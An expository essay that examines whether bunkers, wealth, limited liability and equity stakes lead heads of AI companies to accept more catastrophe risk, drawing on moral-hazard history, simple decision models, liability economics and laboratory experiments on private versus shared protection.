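# Do private hedges against catastrophe make AI developers take more risk?

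## The question and the terms it needs

A leader who expects to escape a disaster has less reason to prevent it. Critics make this claim about the very rich, and it matters most for the people who run frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of these people are building AI while warning that it could cause a catastrophe. They can afford shelters and remote land, and company law limits what they would owe if their products did great harm. If those protections lead them to expect smaller personal losses from a catastrophe, they may accept risks that everyone else would refuse.

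A private hedge is anything that lowers a decision-maker's own loss in a catastrophe without lowering other people's. Tail risks are small chances of very large losses. Nobody appears to have measured whether private hedges change how AI developers treat tail risks, so the evidence has to come from related cases: volunteers in laboratory experiments, bankers, legislators, and companies that can go bankrupt before paying for the harm they did. How far this evidence applies to AI developers depends on the hedge and the disaster, and public arguments about bunkers tend to lump different hedges and disasters together.

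### From fire insurance to "the event"

Economists call it moral hazard when people take more risk, or less care, because someone else bears part of the loss. An example is a car owner who stops locking the car because it is fully insured against theft.

The term "moral hazard" comes from the insurance trade. The legal scholar Tom Baker (1996), in *On the Genealogy of Moral Hazard*, found its earliest use in an American fire-insurance guide first published in 1862, where it meant the danger that someone has a motive to burn property down or let it burn. Insurers of the period applied the term both to people of doubtful character and to contracts that would tempt respectable people. An 1867 handbook instructed Aetna's agents to ask whether an applicant was quarrelsome, short of money or trying to sell out, and stated that "the insured should never make money by a loss." Insurers charged a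 higher premium for a wooden building, but refused to issue a policy if the moral hazard was bad.

Kenneth Arrow brought the idea of moral hazard into economics in a 1963 article on medical care. He argued that insurance works best when the insured person has no control over the insured event, but that in practice people always have some, since carelessness affects the chance of a house fire. Arrow saw this as a practical limit on insurance but still wanted much more of it. Later economists dropped the insurers' talk of character and focused on incentives. According to Baker, they came to see moral hazard wherever people share risk, including in bankruptcy law and corporate organisation as well as insurance.

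Once the concept had stretched that far, a bunker could count as insurance too. Ron Hubbard, who runs the Texas firm Atlas Survival Shelters, told Holly Baxter in *Apocalypse now?* that the world's elite buy bunkers "because they want some insurance in case the world really goes down." Baxter draws the moral-hazard conclusion that the more the ultra-rich spend on private fortresses, the less incentive they have to strengthen the public's defences.

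The argument became famous through a story that the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff told in his 2018 essay *Survival of the Richest* and retold at greater length in *Step this way and escape the apocalypse* (2022). Five very rich men paid him about half his annual professor's salary to come to a desert resort. He expected to give a talk on the future of technology, but they wanted to ask him questions. They began with bitcoin and ethereum and moved on to whether New Zealand or Alaska would suffer less from the climate crisis. Then the head of a brokerage house, who had nearly finished building an underground bunker system, asked how he could keep authority over his guards after "the event", their term for whatever brings society down, such as a virus, a nuclear explosion, social unrest or a computer hack. The men spent the rest of the hour on that question, considering combination locks on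 the food supply, disciplinary collars for the guards, and replacing the guards with robots.

Rushkoff calls the reasoning behind such plans the "insulation equation," in which a person works out whether they can earn enough money to be safe from the damage done by earning it. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Douglas Rushkoff ’83 Explains the Post-Apocalyptic Plans of the Rich*, he described this kind of insulation as the new American dream.

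Rushkoff's account of the meeting is weak evidence because it relies only on his memory of a private conversation. *Doomsday bunkers, Mars and the mindset*, a review in The Conversation, notes that he identifies neither the men nor the place. In his 2018 essay, he says the five men came from hedge funds, but by 2022 he says they came from technology investing as well. He does not describe any of them as running an AI company.

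His own account also supports a different explanation, that the men turned to bunkers because they had already given up on preventing a catastrophe. In 2018 he wrote that they had no interest in avoiding a calamity because they were convinced it was too late. He repeated the point in Tech Policy Press' *Douglas Rushkoff on the Escape Fantasies of the Tech Billionaires*, describing powerful people who felt unable to influence the future and so prepared for it. From outside, a man who builds a shelter because he has given up on prevention looks the same as one whose shelter has made him careless. Only the careless man is a case of moral hazard, since taking away the other man's bunker would not make him try harder to prevent a catastrophe.

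Bunkers also differ from insurance because a bunker has no insurer. Will Braynen (2013), in *Moral Dimensions of Moral Hazards*, describes moral hazard as a tendency to take on more risk when someone else bears the losses from bad luck. A bunker owner who grows careless fits that description, since the carelessness harms other people. But insurers set deductibles and turn applicants away, and Baker argues that economists exaggerate moral hazard partly because their models leave such controls out. Nobody raises a bunker owner's premium when the owner starts doing something dangerous, so a model without these controls may fit this kind of hedge better than it fits ordinary insurance.

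### What each hedge protects

Even a leader with no hedge would have reason to neglect most of the harm from an AI disaster, because most of it would fall on others. A cost that falls on people other than the one who decides is called an externality. An example is the sleep that neighbours lose when someone throws an all-night party. A private hedge affects only the leader's own share of the loss. That share is tiny compared with the total, though a selfish leader may care about it more than the rest. So even proof that an AI company was indifferent to outsiders would not show that hedges were to blame.

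Wealth, shelters, second residences and relocation plans are personal hedges, which give limited protection to life and comfort. Hubbard's more elaborate bunkers can supply filtered air for 30 days, enough for a family in a short emergency. Rushkoff thinks long stays would probably fail, because contamination can ruin a sealed indoor garden and people on a private island depend on deliveries by sea and air even more than city dwellers depend on shops.

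Legal hedges protect personal wealth. The most common is limited liability, the rule that a company's owners can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts. If two sisters put $20,000 into a café company and it fails, they lose the $20,000, but unpaid suppliers cannot take their homes. Executives also have indemnity, the company's promise to pay what they owe because of decisions made on its behalf, and directors' and officers' insurance, which pays legal costs and damages when someone sues them over those decisions.

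Poverty can also work as a hedge. A person or company is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. If an uninsured driver with $2,000 in the bank causes a $500,000 injury, the victim can collect only $2,000, so damages give the driver no reason to care whether the injury was worth $5,000 or $500,000. Requiring people to carry liability insurance helps victims, but the legal scholar Kenneth Abraham points out that the same insurance that lets defendants pay more of what they owe may also make them worry less about owing it.

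None of this does much to protect a leader's reputation. An insurer can pay for good lawyers, and a settlement can keep some evidence out of court, but a leader whose product killed thousands of people would still be infamous. Prison is just as hard to insure against. The political scientist Christopher Adolph discusses the general problem in a 2019 teaching note, *Misapplying moral hazard*. He argues that moral hazard explains behaviour well when cover is nearly complete and the loss is purely financial, as when flood insurance encourages people to build expensive houses on land that floods. He thinks it explains behaviour badly when the loss is injury or death, which no payment can make good. He tests this on the old theory that seat belts make drivers reckless, citing a 2007 study by David Houston and Lilliard Richardson which found that belt laws, if anything, reduced risk-taking.

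If Adolph is right, limited liability should tempt an AI leader to take risks more than a bunker does, because a bunker still leaves its owner underground, in danger, and without most of the pleasures of being rich. But his argument may not apply to AI leaders, since he expects modest protection to leave behaviour unchanged "especially when the benefits of risk-taking are very small." Driving a little faster brings very little benefit, but being first to build a transformative technology could bring a great deal, and then even a partial hedge might change a close decision.

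### Which hedge works against which disaster

AI could cause losses of very different sizes. Companies can pay for the smaller ones, such as those from a data leak or a faulty product. Some companies can now pay for large losses too. Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as a $1 trillion public company. Victims could collect less than that, though, because market value is based on expected future profits and would fall as claims came in.

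A survivable catastrophe is a disaster that some people can escape or wait out, such as a pandemic, a collapse of public order or a long infrastructure failure. Its costs could exceed what any company could pay. An extinction-level catastrophe would kill everyone, including people who had hedged against it.

| Private hedge | Protects | Loss the company can pay | Survivable catastrophe | Extinction-level catastrophe |
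|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal wealth | Comfort, sometimes life | Yes, if the money is not all in the company's shares | Partly; it buys supplies and transport early, and little once money stops working | No |
| Shelter, second residence, relocation plan | Life and comfort | Irrelevant | Partly, while supplies last and guards stay loyal | No |
| Limited liability | Fortune outside the company | Little needed, since the company pays | Yes; claims stop at the company's assets | No |
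| Indemnity, directors' and officers' insurance | Fortune | Yes, up to the policy limit or what the company can afford | Weakly; the claims could exhaust both | No |

The worry is strongest for the middle column of disasters, in which a leader could plausibly survive and stay rich while millions of others did not. Legal and personal hedges cover different disasters within that column. Limited liability matters after a pandemic that leaves the courts working. If public order collapses, nobody will be suing, so only personal hedges such as food and guards help.

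No hedge in the table works against extinction, so a rational and well-informed leader should fear extinction as much with a bunker as without one. But leaders may be misinformed, and their decisions depend on perceived insurability, meaning how much of their own loss they believe their hedges would remove. They can overestimate or underestimate this. Rushkoff told Baxter that the technology billionaires who built bunkers had lately begun to hope instead that they would live to upload their minds to the cloud. Anyone who believed that would feel hedged against almost everything, including human extinction.

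### Four links

The claim about AI developers is a chain, and it breaks if any one of its links is false.

1. *Leaders hold private hedges.* This is the easiest link to check, from property records, company filings and the leaders' own remarks. Limited liability needs no digging, since it comes with the corporate form. For personal hedges there are many press reports, some of which Maggie Harrison Dupré (2025), in *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society*, gathers, and they need careful reading. Early Anthropic staff, for instance, discussed buying remote land as a refuge from an AI disaster, but according to Vesti.az's *В Anthropic обсуждали убежище на случай ИИ-катастрофы* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal story, that was talk and not a purchase.

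2. *They believe the hedges work.* Here the evidence is what leaders say and what they spend, and spending is a poor guide. Hubbard told Baxter that many of his clients put no more than half a million dollars into a bunker. That is 0.05 percent of a billion-dollar fortune, a sum its owner might well pay for a shelter with a slim chance of working. Some clients, he added, treat a bunker like a Ferrari in the drive. And the brokerage head who asked Rushkoff about his guards had paid for a bunker system while plainly doubting that it would keep him safe.

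3. *The belief changes their choices.* Laboratory experiments can test this by giving some participants protection and withholding it from others. Outside the laboratory, researchers can look at bankers, legislators or executives whose personal exposure changed, and at companies that could escape damages through insolvency. Such comparisons also help to separate carelessness from the despair that Rushkoff described. There is some reason for doubt in advance. Baker's reading of the insurance literature is that cover changes what people do to recover from a loss more than what they do to prevent one: health insurance sends people to the doctor more often without obviously making them sicker. The worry about AI is entirely about prevention.

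4. *The change is large beside other causes.* Competition, expected profit and sincere optimism about safety could all push a company towards risk if no one in it owned so much as a torch. Economic models can show what the size of a hedge's effect depends on, field studies can put numbers on it in other industries, and company finances show how much a developer stands to lose in the first place. Much also turns on whether leaders think the outcome is in their hands, which the standard theory of moral hazard takes for granted. A leader who believes that a rival will build the same system next year expects to face the same catastrophe either way, and for that leader a bunker changes very little about the decision to go ahead.

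## What economic models predict

An economic model can show how much a hedge would matter to someone who weighed gains against losses, and which facts the answer depends on. It can't prove that AI leaders take more risk because of their hedges. Personal and legal hedges need separate models, one of a person and one of a company.

### A leader deciding whether to go ahead

Suppose the head of an AI company must decide whether to release a system that could cause a catastrophe. Releasing it would bring the leader a private benefit, B, which might be money, fame or satisfaction. The chance of catastrophe is p, and a catastrophe would cost the leader L if they had no protection. A share s of the possible catastrophes is survivable, and the leader believes that a hedge would remove a share h of their loss in those. A leader who cares only about their own outcome goes ahead if

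B > p × L × (1 − s × h)

Let the benefit be 1 and the loss 20, so that a catastrophe would hurt the leader twenty times as much as success would please them. A leader with no hedge then accepts any risk below 5 percent, since 5 percent of 20 is 1. Now give the leader a shelter that they believe would remove 80 percent of their loss, and suppose that half of the possible catastrophes are survivable. The shelter cuts the average loss by 40 percent, from 20 to 12, and the leader accepts a risk of up to 8.3 percent. Other values of s and h give other limits:

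| Share of catastrophes that are survivable | Limit if the hedge removes 20% of the loss | Limit if it removes 80% | Limit if it removes all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 5.1% | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| 50% | 5.6% | 8.3% | 10.0% |
| 90% | 6.1% | 17.9% | 50.0% |

The limit is constant in the top row, because no shelter helps against extinction, but rises steeply in the bottom row. Two leaders with identical bunkers could therefore behave very differently if one worried mainly about engineered pandemics and the other about human extinction.

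A hedge changes the decision only in close cases. The shelter that raises the limit from 5 to 8.3 percent matters only to a leader who puts the chance of catastrophe between those two figures. A leader who puts it at 2 percent would go ahead without the shelter, and one who puts it at 20 percent would hold back even with it.

How much protection the leader expects from the hedge matters more than how much it provides. If the shelter would remove only 20 percent of the loss, the correct risk limit is 5.6 percent. A leader who believes it would remove 80 percent accepts up to 8.3 percent, so about five-sixths of the extra risk comes from overestimating the shelter. An honest engineer's report could therefore reduce the risk almost as much as removing the shelter.

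Society's limit is much lower than any of these. Suppose the release would bring society a total benefit of 1,000, and a catastrophe would cause it a loss of 100,000. Society should then accept a risk of no more than 1 percent. The hedged leader's limit is 7.3 percentage points higher, and 4 of those points exist before anyone builds a shelter.

Those 4 points arise because the leader gets a thousandth of the total benefit but bears only a five-thousandth of the total loss. If they also got only a five-thousandth of the benefit, they would stop at 1 percent, as society should, even though others would still bear nearly all of the harm. A hedge widens the gap by further reducing the leader's share of the losses.

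### Shrinking a loss or preventing it

A homeowner who fears fire can install sprinklers, which limit the damage, or replace old wiring, which makes a fire less likely. Ehrlich and Becker (1972), in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, called the first self-insurance and the second self-protection. A leader's bunker is self-insurance, while safety research is self-protection that also protects everyone else.

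A shelter and safety work reduce the same expected loss, so having one makes the other less valuable. In the model, cutting the chance of catastrophe from 5 to 4 percent is worth 0.2 to a leader with no shelter and 0.12 to a leader with one. If the safety work would reduce the leader's payoff by 0.15 through expense and delay, only a leader without a shelter would do it, which is the moral-hazard claim about bunkers in its simplest form.

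The substitution also works in the other direction, because safer AI makes a shelter less valuable. A shelter reduces the leader's expected loss by 0.4 when the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent, but by only 0.08 when it is 1 percent. Leaders who think they have made AI safe therefore have much less reason to build a shelter than leaders who think disaster is likely. If a survey found more shelters among the heads of riskier companies, it would not show whether having a shelter led them to take more risk or whether the risk led them to build one.

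Ordinary insurance can instead encourage people to reduce risk. Courbage (2001), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice*, restates Ehrlich and Becker's results that buying insurance replaces self-insurance but can go together with self-protection. If an insurer checks the wiring and charges a lower premium for a safe house, buying a policy gives the owner a new reason to rewire. If the insurer cannot check, the policy only makes a fire less costly to the owner. A bunker works like the unchecked policy because there is no insurer to reward its owner for reducing the risk.

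Even so, theories about losses like house fires may be a poor guide to a leader's fear of death. Cook and Graham pointed out that Ehrlich and Becker's theory covers goods that people can value at market prices, and that things with no perfect substitute need a separate theory. A leader who survives in a bunker may have lost friends, family and a working society, so h might be small even if the shelter works as promised.

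### Why wealth could make a leader more careful

Rich people may also have more to lose. If wealth doubles L from 20 to 40, a leader with the same shelter accepts a risk of only 4.2 percent, which is less than a leader with no shelter and an L of 20 would accept. The effects of the shelter and the higher L cancel out when L is about 33. So wealth leads people to take more risk only if it protects them more than it raises the value of what they could lose.

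*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) gives a reason to expect a large effect on L. Jones, a Stanford economist, asks how long a society should run an AI that makes people richer but might kill everyone. In the basic version, the AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. Jones compares the extra consumption with the value of the lives at risk. In the United States, a year of life is worth around $250,000, about six times average annual consumption per person. Society should keep the AI running as long as this multiple is below the growth rate divided by the extinction risk, which is ten in this version.

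Growth raises the multiple. As people get richer, another dollar matters less to them, while another year of life matters more because they can enjoy it in greater comfort. How quickly this happens depends on the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its appeal. With a coefficient of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If the risk of extinction is 1 percent a year, society should then run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a coefficient of 2, wellbeing has an upper limit, and society should stop after four and a half years, having become 57 percent richer at a 4 percent risk of extinction. If the risk were 2 percent a year, society should not start in either case.

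Jones infers that poor people would be more willing to take the gamble, and that rich or very risk-averse people would be much less willing. In his formula, the effect of wealth depends heavily on the coefficient. At average American consumption, a person should accept an extinction risk of up to 1.7 percent a year in return for 10 percent growth. For someone who consumes ten times as much, the limit falls to 1.2 percent if the coefficient is 1, and to 0.14 percent if it is 2. The second drop would far outweigh the effect of the shelter in the earlier example, which raised the leader's limit by only two-thirds.

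Whether this describes AI leaders depends on what they want. Jones's model treats the benefit of AI as extra consumption, which is of little use to a billionaire. But a billionaire might still want to be the first to build a superhuman machine, and the desire for fame or power may not fade with wealth as the desire for consumption does. In that case B could rise along with L, and wealth would not necessarily make AI leaders more careful.

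Jones also treats a disaster that kills a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10 percent chance of human extinction, because either way an individual faces a 10 percent chance of dying. The two risks are not equivalent for someone with a private hedge. A leader with a shelter could reasonably hope to survive the smaller disaster, but the shelter would not help if everyone died.

### When the reward is a longer life

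The caution in Jones's results mostly disappears if AI can also extend life. In his model of AI as a one-off gamble, with the coefficient set at 2, society should accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9 percent in return for 10 percent growth. Infinite consumption would raise that limit only to 7.1 percent. But if AI also halved the death rate, the limit would rise from 4.9 to 29 percent. Longer life has the larger effect because people who are already rich may have little use for more consumption but can still want to live longer.

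The philosopher Nick Bostrom carries this reasoning further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which asks when a superhuman AI should arrive if only the interests of people now alive count. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that a successful launch would raise this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching at once would then lengthen the average person's expected life as long as the chance of killing everyone was below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

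That calculation compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk, waiting is often better, though usually for less than ten years. In a more detailed version, safety research moves fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, and the best plan is often to pause for some months or a few years just before release. So a selfish person who would accept a 97 percent risk if the alternative were no AI at all might still insist on a pause that could reduce that risk.

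Bostrom finds that people would disagree about when to launch, because those who are old, ill, poor or unhappy gain most from an early launch, while comfortable and secure people lose less by waiting for a safer one. This gives some support to the idea that wealth makes people careful, but age may have the opposite effect. If success adds 20 years to everyone's life, a person with 60 years left should accept a risk of death of up to 25 percent, but a person with 20 years left should accept up to 50 percent. An elderly founder who hopes AI will cure ageing might therefore be reckless without owning any shelter, while a young founder with a large bunker might prefer to wait.

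In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Replying to objections on the forum LessWrong, under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not argue that his narrow viewpoint was the correct one. That dispute is about what humanity should do. The paper leaves out future generations, which is reasonable for describing what a selfish leader might do, because a selfish leader would leave them out too. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept more. None of these arguments depends on anyone having a private hedge against catastrophe.

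### AI shares as a hedge against AI

AI could also hurt people without killing anyone, by making their work worthless. Owning part of an AI company gives some protection against that, since the company may prosper while wages fall.

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) models this kind of protection. Chen is an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, and AI agents wrote all of the paper except a preface, following his outline. In the model, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household's consumption falls by 25 percent. The dividends of AI companies more than triple, so households bid up AI shares as insurance against the leap. If the yearly chance of a leap is 1 percent, investors pay twice as much for a dollar of AI dividends as for a dollar of other dividends. The premium shrinks if the leap might also cause extinction,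 because investors would not survive to benefit from their shares. If a leap has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, AI dividends cost 1.7 times as much as others.

Ordinary households cannot fully protect themselves by buying AI stock, because much of the valuable stock belongs to founders and early investors and is not for sale to the public. A founder's stake is a private hedge because it reduces the founder's loss if AI wrecks the job market and does nothing for anyone else. A shelter does not protect against that loss, and founders get their stake by starting the company, without having to buy it.

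Chen also shows how such a hedge could change what people want from AI policy. Suppose AI offers a household a 70 percent chance of more than doubling its consumption and a 30 percent chance of losing a quarter of it. A household with a risk-aversion coefficient of 4 would accept the gamble, but one with a coefficient of 10 would refuse and might prefer, at some cost to itself, to have the government block AI altogether. That more cautious household would support AI if it could buy founders' shares and so secure its part of the gains whatever happened. In the preface, Chen warns that this result holds only if extinction risk is left out.

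So the unhedged public could rationally want to stop a technology that its hedged founders rationally want to build. This matches the worry about private hedges, but Chen concludes that more people should be hedged, through wider ownership or government transfers. In his model AI makes society richer on average, so stopping it would be a loss. Whether a hedge does harm therefore depends partly on whether the risk is worth taking for society as a whole.

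A founder's shares are also a poor hedge against a disaster caused by the company's own product, because victims' claims could make the shares worthless. A founder whose wealth was all in the company would then lose more than most people. So while owning the shares can make a founder less worried about mass unemployment, it can also make them more worried about lawsuits.

### A company that cannot pay for the harm

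*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models how much risk people and companies take when they couldn't pay in full for the harm they might cause. In one example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets is considering building a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the company could lose no more than its $100 million. It might therefore build a plant that society would be better off without, and spend too little on making it safe.

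The same arithmetic applies to an AI company. Suppose its system has a 1 percent chance of causing $200 billion of harm, and a $0.3 billion precaution would cut that chance to 0.5 percent. The precaution reduces the expected harm by $1 billion, so society gains. But a company with only $20 billion to lose reduces its own expected loss by just $0.1 billion, or 0.5 percent of $20 billion, so it skips the precaution. It would take the precaution only if it had more than $60 billion to lose.

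The company with $20 billion also has too strong an incentive to build the system in the first place. It expects to pay $0.2 billion in damages if it skips the precaution, so it goes ahead with any project worth more than that to it. The expected cost to society is at least $1.3 billion even if the company takes the precaution, which costs $0.3 billion and leaves $1 billion in expected harm. If a project is worth between $0.2 billion and $1.3 billion to the company and benefits no one else, the company would pursue it even though society should reject it.

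Companies in this position have the least reason to prevent the largest losses. A measure such as a reliable emergency shutdown might leave the chance of an accident at 1 percent but halve the harm from $200 billion to $100 billion. This would also reduce expected harm by $1 billion. But it would be worth nothing to a company with $20 billion, since even the smaller accident would bankrupt it. If the measure also cost $0.3 billion, a company would pay for it only if it had more than $130 billion to lose.

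Limited assets could even lead a company to choose the more dangerous of two designs. Say one design has a 2 percent chance of causing $20 billion of harm, and the other has a 1 percent chance of causing $200 billion. The expected harm is $0.4 billion from the first and $2 billion from the second. But a company with $20 billion in assets can't pay more than that in either case, so it expects to pay $0.4 billion for the first design and only $0.2 billion for the second. It therefore prefers the second, which is five times as harmful on average.

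These figures assume strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Shavell found that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, where a company pays only if it did not take reasonable care. In the AI example, taking the precaution would then free the company from all damages. This cuts its expected payments by 1 percent of its assets instead of half a percent, so it takes the precaution if it has more than $30 billion to lose. But a careful company pays nothing for the harm that remains, so it may still build a system that society would be better off without. Negligence also requires courts to know what reasonable care is, which is difficult for a technology that changes every few months.

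Insurance can make a company more or less careful, for much the same reason as in Ehrlich and Becker's theory. The company with $20 billion would not choose to buy full cover, because at a fair price it would pay $2 billion to avoid an expected bill of $0.2 billion. If the law forced it to buy cover and the insurer could see whether it had taken the precaution, taking it would cut the premium from $2 billion to $1 billion, so the company would spend the $0.3 billion. If the insurer could not see this, the precaution would earn no discount and the company would skip it. An insured company with $100 billion would skip it too, although it would have paid for the precaution if uninsured.

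The judgment-proof problem is the strongest theoretical case for a link between a legal hedge and risk-taking. It doesn't require mistaken beliefs or unusual preferences, and the potential loss can be purely financial. But in a later paper, Shavell (2005) notes that the parties in his model are individuals, and that many but not all of his conclusions should apply to companies. The effect also disappears if a company has enough to lose. A company with $500 billion in assets that courts could reach would take every precaution in these examples.

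### Limited liability when nobody knows the harm

Shavell assumes that companies know the odds of an accident. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) instead models a developer who does not know how harmful a new AI system will be. Systems that differ more from existing ones are more useful, but their harm is more uncertain. The developer chooses how novel to make the system, and then whether to test it on a small group or release it to everyone at once.

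The developer in this model has no private hedge and suffers from any harm just as every household does. That barely restrains the developer, because they can charge users for the full value of the system but bear only one person's share of the harm. In a country of a million households, the developer would release a system that did about a million times as much harm as society should accept. In the earlier example, the leader's limit was only five times society's, because the leader received a small part of the total benefit. The comparison suggests that a developer's share of the profits can affect how much risk they take far more than whether they own a shelter.

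In this model, making the developer pay for all the harm solves the problem completely, because the developer then faces the same costs as society and makes the same choices. The problem returns under limited liability. Guerreiro and his co-authors assume that the developer never pays more than its revenue from the system, so it can ignore the worst outcomes. As a result, it builds something too novel and releases some systems that it should test first.

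Once everyone knows the harm, limited liability no longer affects the developer's decision. If the harm exceeds the revenue, the developer must hand over all its revenue and still suffers personally, so it withdraws the system. A private hedge could weaken this result, because a developer who had escaped to somewhere the harm could not reach would lose nothing by leaving the system on the market, and might leave it there out of pride or hope of future profit. Personal and legal hedges could therefore be more dangerous together than either is alone, though the paper does not study that combination.

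Guerreiro and colleagues propose requiring testing and holding developers liable for the harm they cause, even if that liability is capped. When testing is cheap, this comes close to the best result for society. But they assume that a trial on a tiny group reveals the harm perfectly and causes almost none itself. That is plausible for an app that spreads false rumours, but much less so for a system that could escape from its test environment or whose dangers appear only after millions of people depend on it.

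In a newer version of the paper, *Regulating artificial intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) drop the idea that damages or taxes could solve the problem alone. They assume that developers differ in how risky they believe their systems are, and that a regulator cannot see those beliefs. Under these assumptions, charging developers for harm no longer produces the best outcome. They propose that the regulator decide whether a system can go straight to the public or must first go through a controlled trial, and then use the trial results to approve or withdraw it.

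### What the models assume

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes the idealised assumptions under which economists usually prove such results, namely that everyone is rational, self-interested and perfectly informed, and that the courts work as they should. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, then lists forces that undermine these assumptions, including competition, overconfidence and the expectation of a government bailout. Several of these forces would affect an AI leader's decision more than a bunker would.

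The effect of a private hedge depends heavily on how selfish the leader is. Suppose the leader in the first model counts each unit of other people's gains and losses as a thousandth of one of their own. Others stand to lose almost 100,000, so this adds about 100 to the leader's loss but only 1 to the benefit. The leader's limit falls from 5 to 1.7 percent without a shelter, and is 1.8 percent with one. The shelter therefore raises the limit by only about 0.1 percentage points, compared with 3.3 when the leader is completely selfish. A private hedge makes a large difference only to someone who is almost perfectly selfish, or who does not think about the victims when making the decision.

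Real leaders also have to guess the probabilities. A leader who would stop at a 5 percent risk will go ahead at a true risk of 15 percent if they believe it is 3 percent. Such overconfidence could do more damage than any hedge in the table. Hedges may also contribute to overconfidence, since people who feel protected, or who profit from a risk, might persuade themselves that the risk is small. The model leaves out this effect because it treats p and h as independent.

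Finally, rivals also create risk. Suppose rival companies have already created a 4 percent chance of catastrophe, and one more release would raise it to 6 percent. The leader deciding on that release cannot remove the first 4 percentage points and weighs only the 2 that it would add. At L = 20, the leader's expected loss from those 2 points is 0.4, which is less than the benefit of 1, so the leader goes ahead with or without a shelter.

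Yet competition can also let one hedged leader expose everyone to more risk. For example, five companies might each be able to release the same system, which carries a 7 percent risk of catastrophe. Four of their leaders have no shelter and would accept a risk of up to 5 percent, while the fifth trusts a shelter and would accept up to 8.3 percent. The fifth releases the system even though the other four hold back, and everyone faces the 7 percent risk.

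## Laboratory experiments on private protection and limited liability

An experiment can show whether protection makes people take more risk, unlike a survey of which AI leaders own shelters, because the researcher decides who gets protection. In some experiments, players can pay to protect themselves or help pay to protect everyone. In others, players make risky choices knowing that someone else will bear part of the loss. The participants were mostly students, and most of the stakes were worth no more than the price of a lunch.

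### Protecting yourself or protecting everyone

Villagers on a coast with rising seas can pool their money for a dam around the whole village, or anyone rich enough can build one around their own house. *Self-reliance crowds out group cooperation and increases wealth inequality* (Gross, Veistola and colleagues, 2020) turned this choice into a game for 50 groups of four. In each round, players could put points towards a shared solution, put them towards a private one, or keep them. The shared solution required 180 points and protected the whole group, including players who had contributed nothing. A private solution protected only the player who funded it. Players protected by neither lost every point they had kept.

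Each group played ten rounds with no private solution available and ten rounds at each of four prices for one, from 75 points down to 45. With no private solution available, 78 percent of groups reached the shared solution, and that share fell as the private solution got cheaper. The same groups played at every price, in varying order, so the price almost certainly caused the decline.

In half of the groups, every player received 90 points a round. When private protection was at its lowest price, 45 points, none of these equal groups reached the shared solution, and 93 percent of their members protected themselves. They lost very little by doing so, because paying for a quarter of the shared solution would also have cost 45 points and required trusting the other players. When everyone can afford a hedge that works, people can stop funding shared protection without much harm.

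The other half of the groups contained two players with 120 points and two with 60. At the lowest price, 26 percent of these groups still reached the shared solution, but only 55 percent of members bought private protection, so at least 19 percent of players must have ended up with neither. The two poorer players had 120 points between them and could not pay for the shared solution without help. They also could not buy private protection when it cost 65 or 75 points. The richer players' choices therefore decided whether the poorer ones were safe, much as an AI leader's choices affect people who have no shelter.

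Some richer players paid for shared protection they did not need. Gross and colleagues had measured each player's concern for others in a separate task, in which people divided money between themselves and a stranger. Richer players who were less generous to the stranger also gave less to the shared solution, and their poorer groupmates earned less as a result. Researchers cannot assign generosity at random, so something else about the generous players might explain their contributions.

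Richer players also used private protection as a bargaining tool, tending to withdraw from the shared solution when poorer players contributed little. When only the rich could afford private protection, the poorer players responded by contributing more. A hedge can therefore shift the cost of prevention onto people without one, even if the shared solution still gets built.

Players may buy private protection because they fear that the group will fail, not only because they are selfish. Free-riders hope to benefit from other people's contributions, but players who have protected themselves gain nothing more from a shared solution. Their fear would be close to the despair that Rushkoff described in the men who asked him about bunkers, and researchers cannot always distinguish it from indifference in the game.

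### The private solution trap

Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues (2026), in *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations*, ran a similar game with 7,504 students. They use "private solution trap" to mean that people buy private protection, their group fails to fund a shared solution that would have left it better off, and inequality grows.

Each group had two rich players, who started with 120 units of money, and two poor players, who started with 80. Over ten rounds, they could pay towards a private solution costing 60 units, a shared solution costing 160, or both. Players who ended with either kind of protection kept whatever they had not spent, and everyone else lost everything. If each player paid a quarter of the shared cost, the possible results would compare as follows:

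| Outcome | Each rich player keeps | Each poor player keeps | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four share the cost of the shared solution | 80 | 40 | 240 |
| All four buy private protection | 60 | 20 | 160 |
| The rich buy private protection and the poor have none | 60 | 0 | 120 |
| Nobody has protection | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Private protection was wasteful here, unlike the cheapest option in the Dutch game. A rich player paid 20 units more for it than for an equal share of the shared solution, but no longer had to rely on the others. It cost a poor player three-quarters of everything they had.

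Among rich players, 62.1 percent bought private protection, compared with 32.0 percent of poor players. The rich bought it more often in all 34 countries. They put 31.3 percent of their wealth into the shared solution, while the poor put in 39.8 percent of theirs. At the end, 15.7 percent of poor players had neither private nor shared protection, compared with 6.4 percent of rich players.

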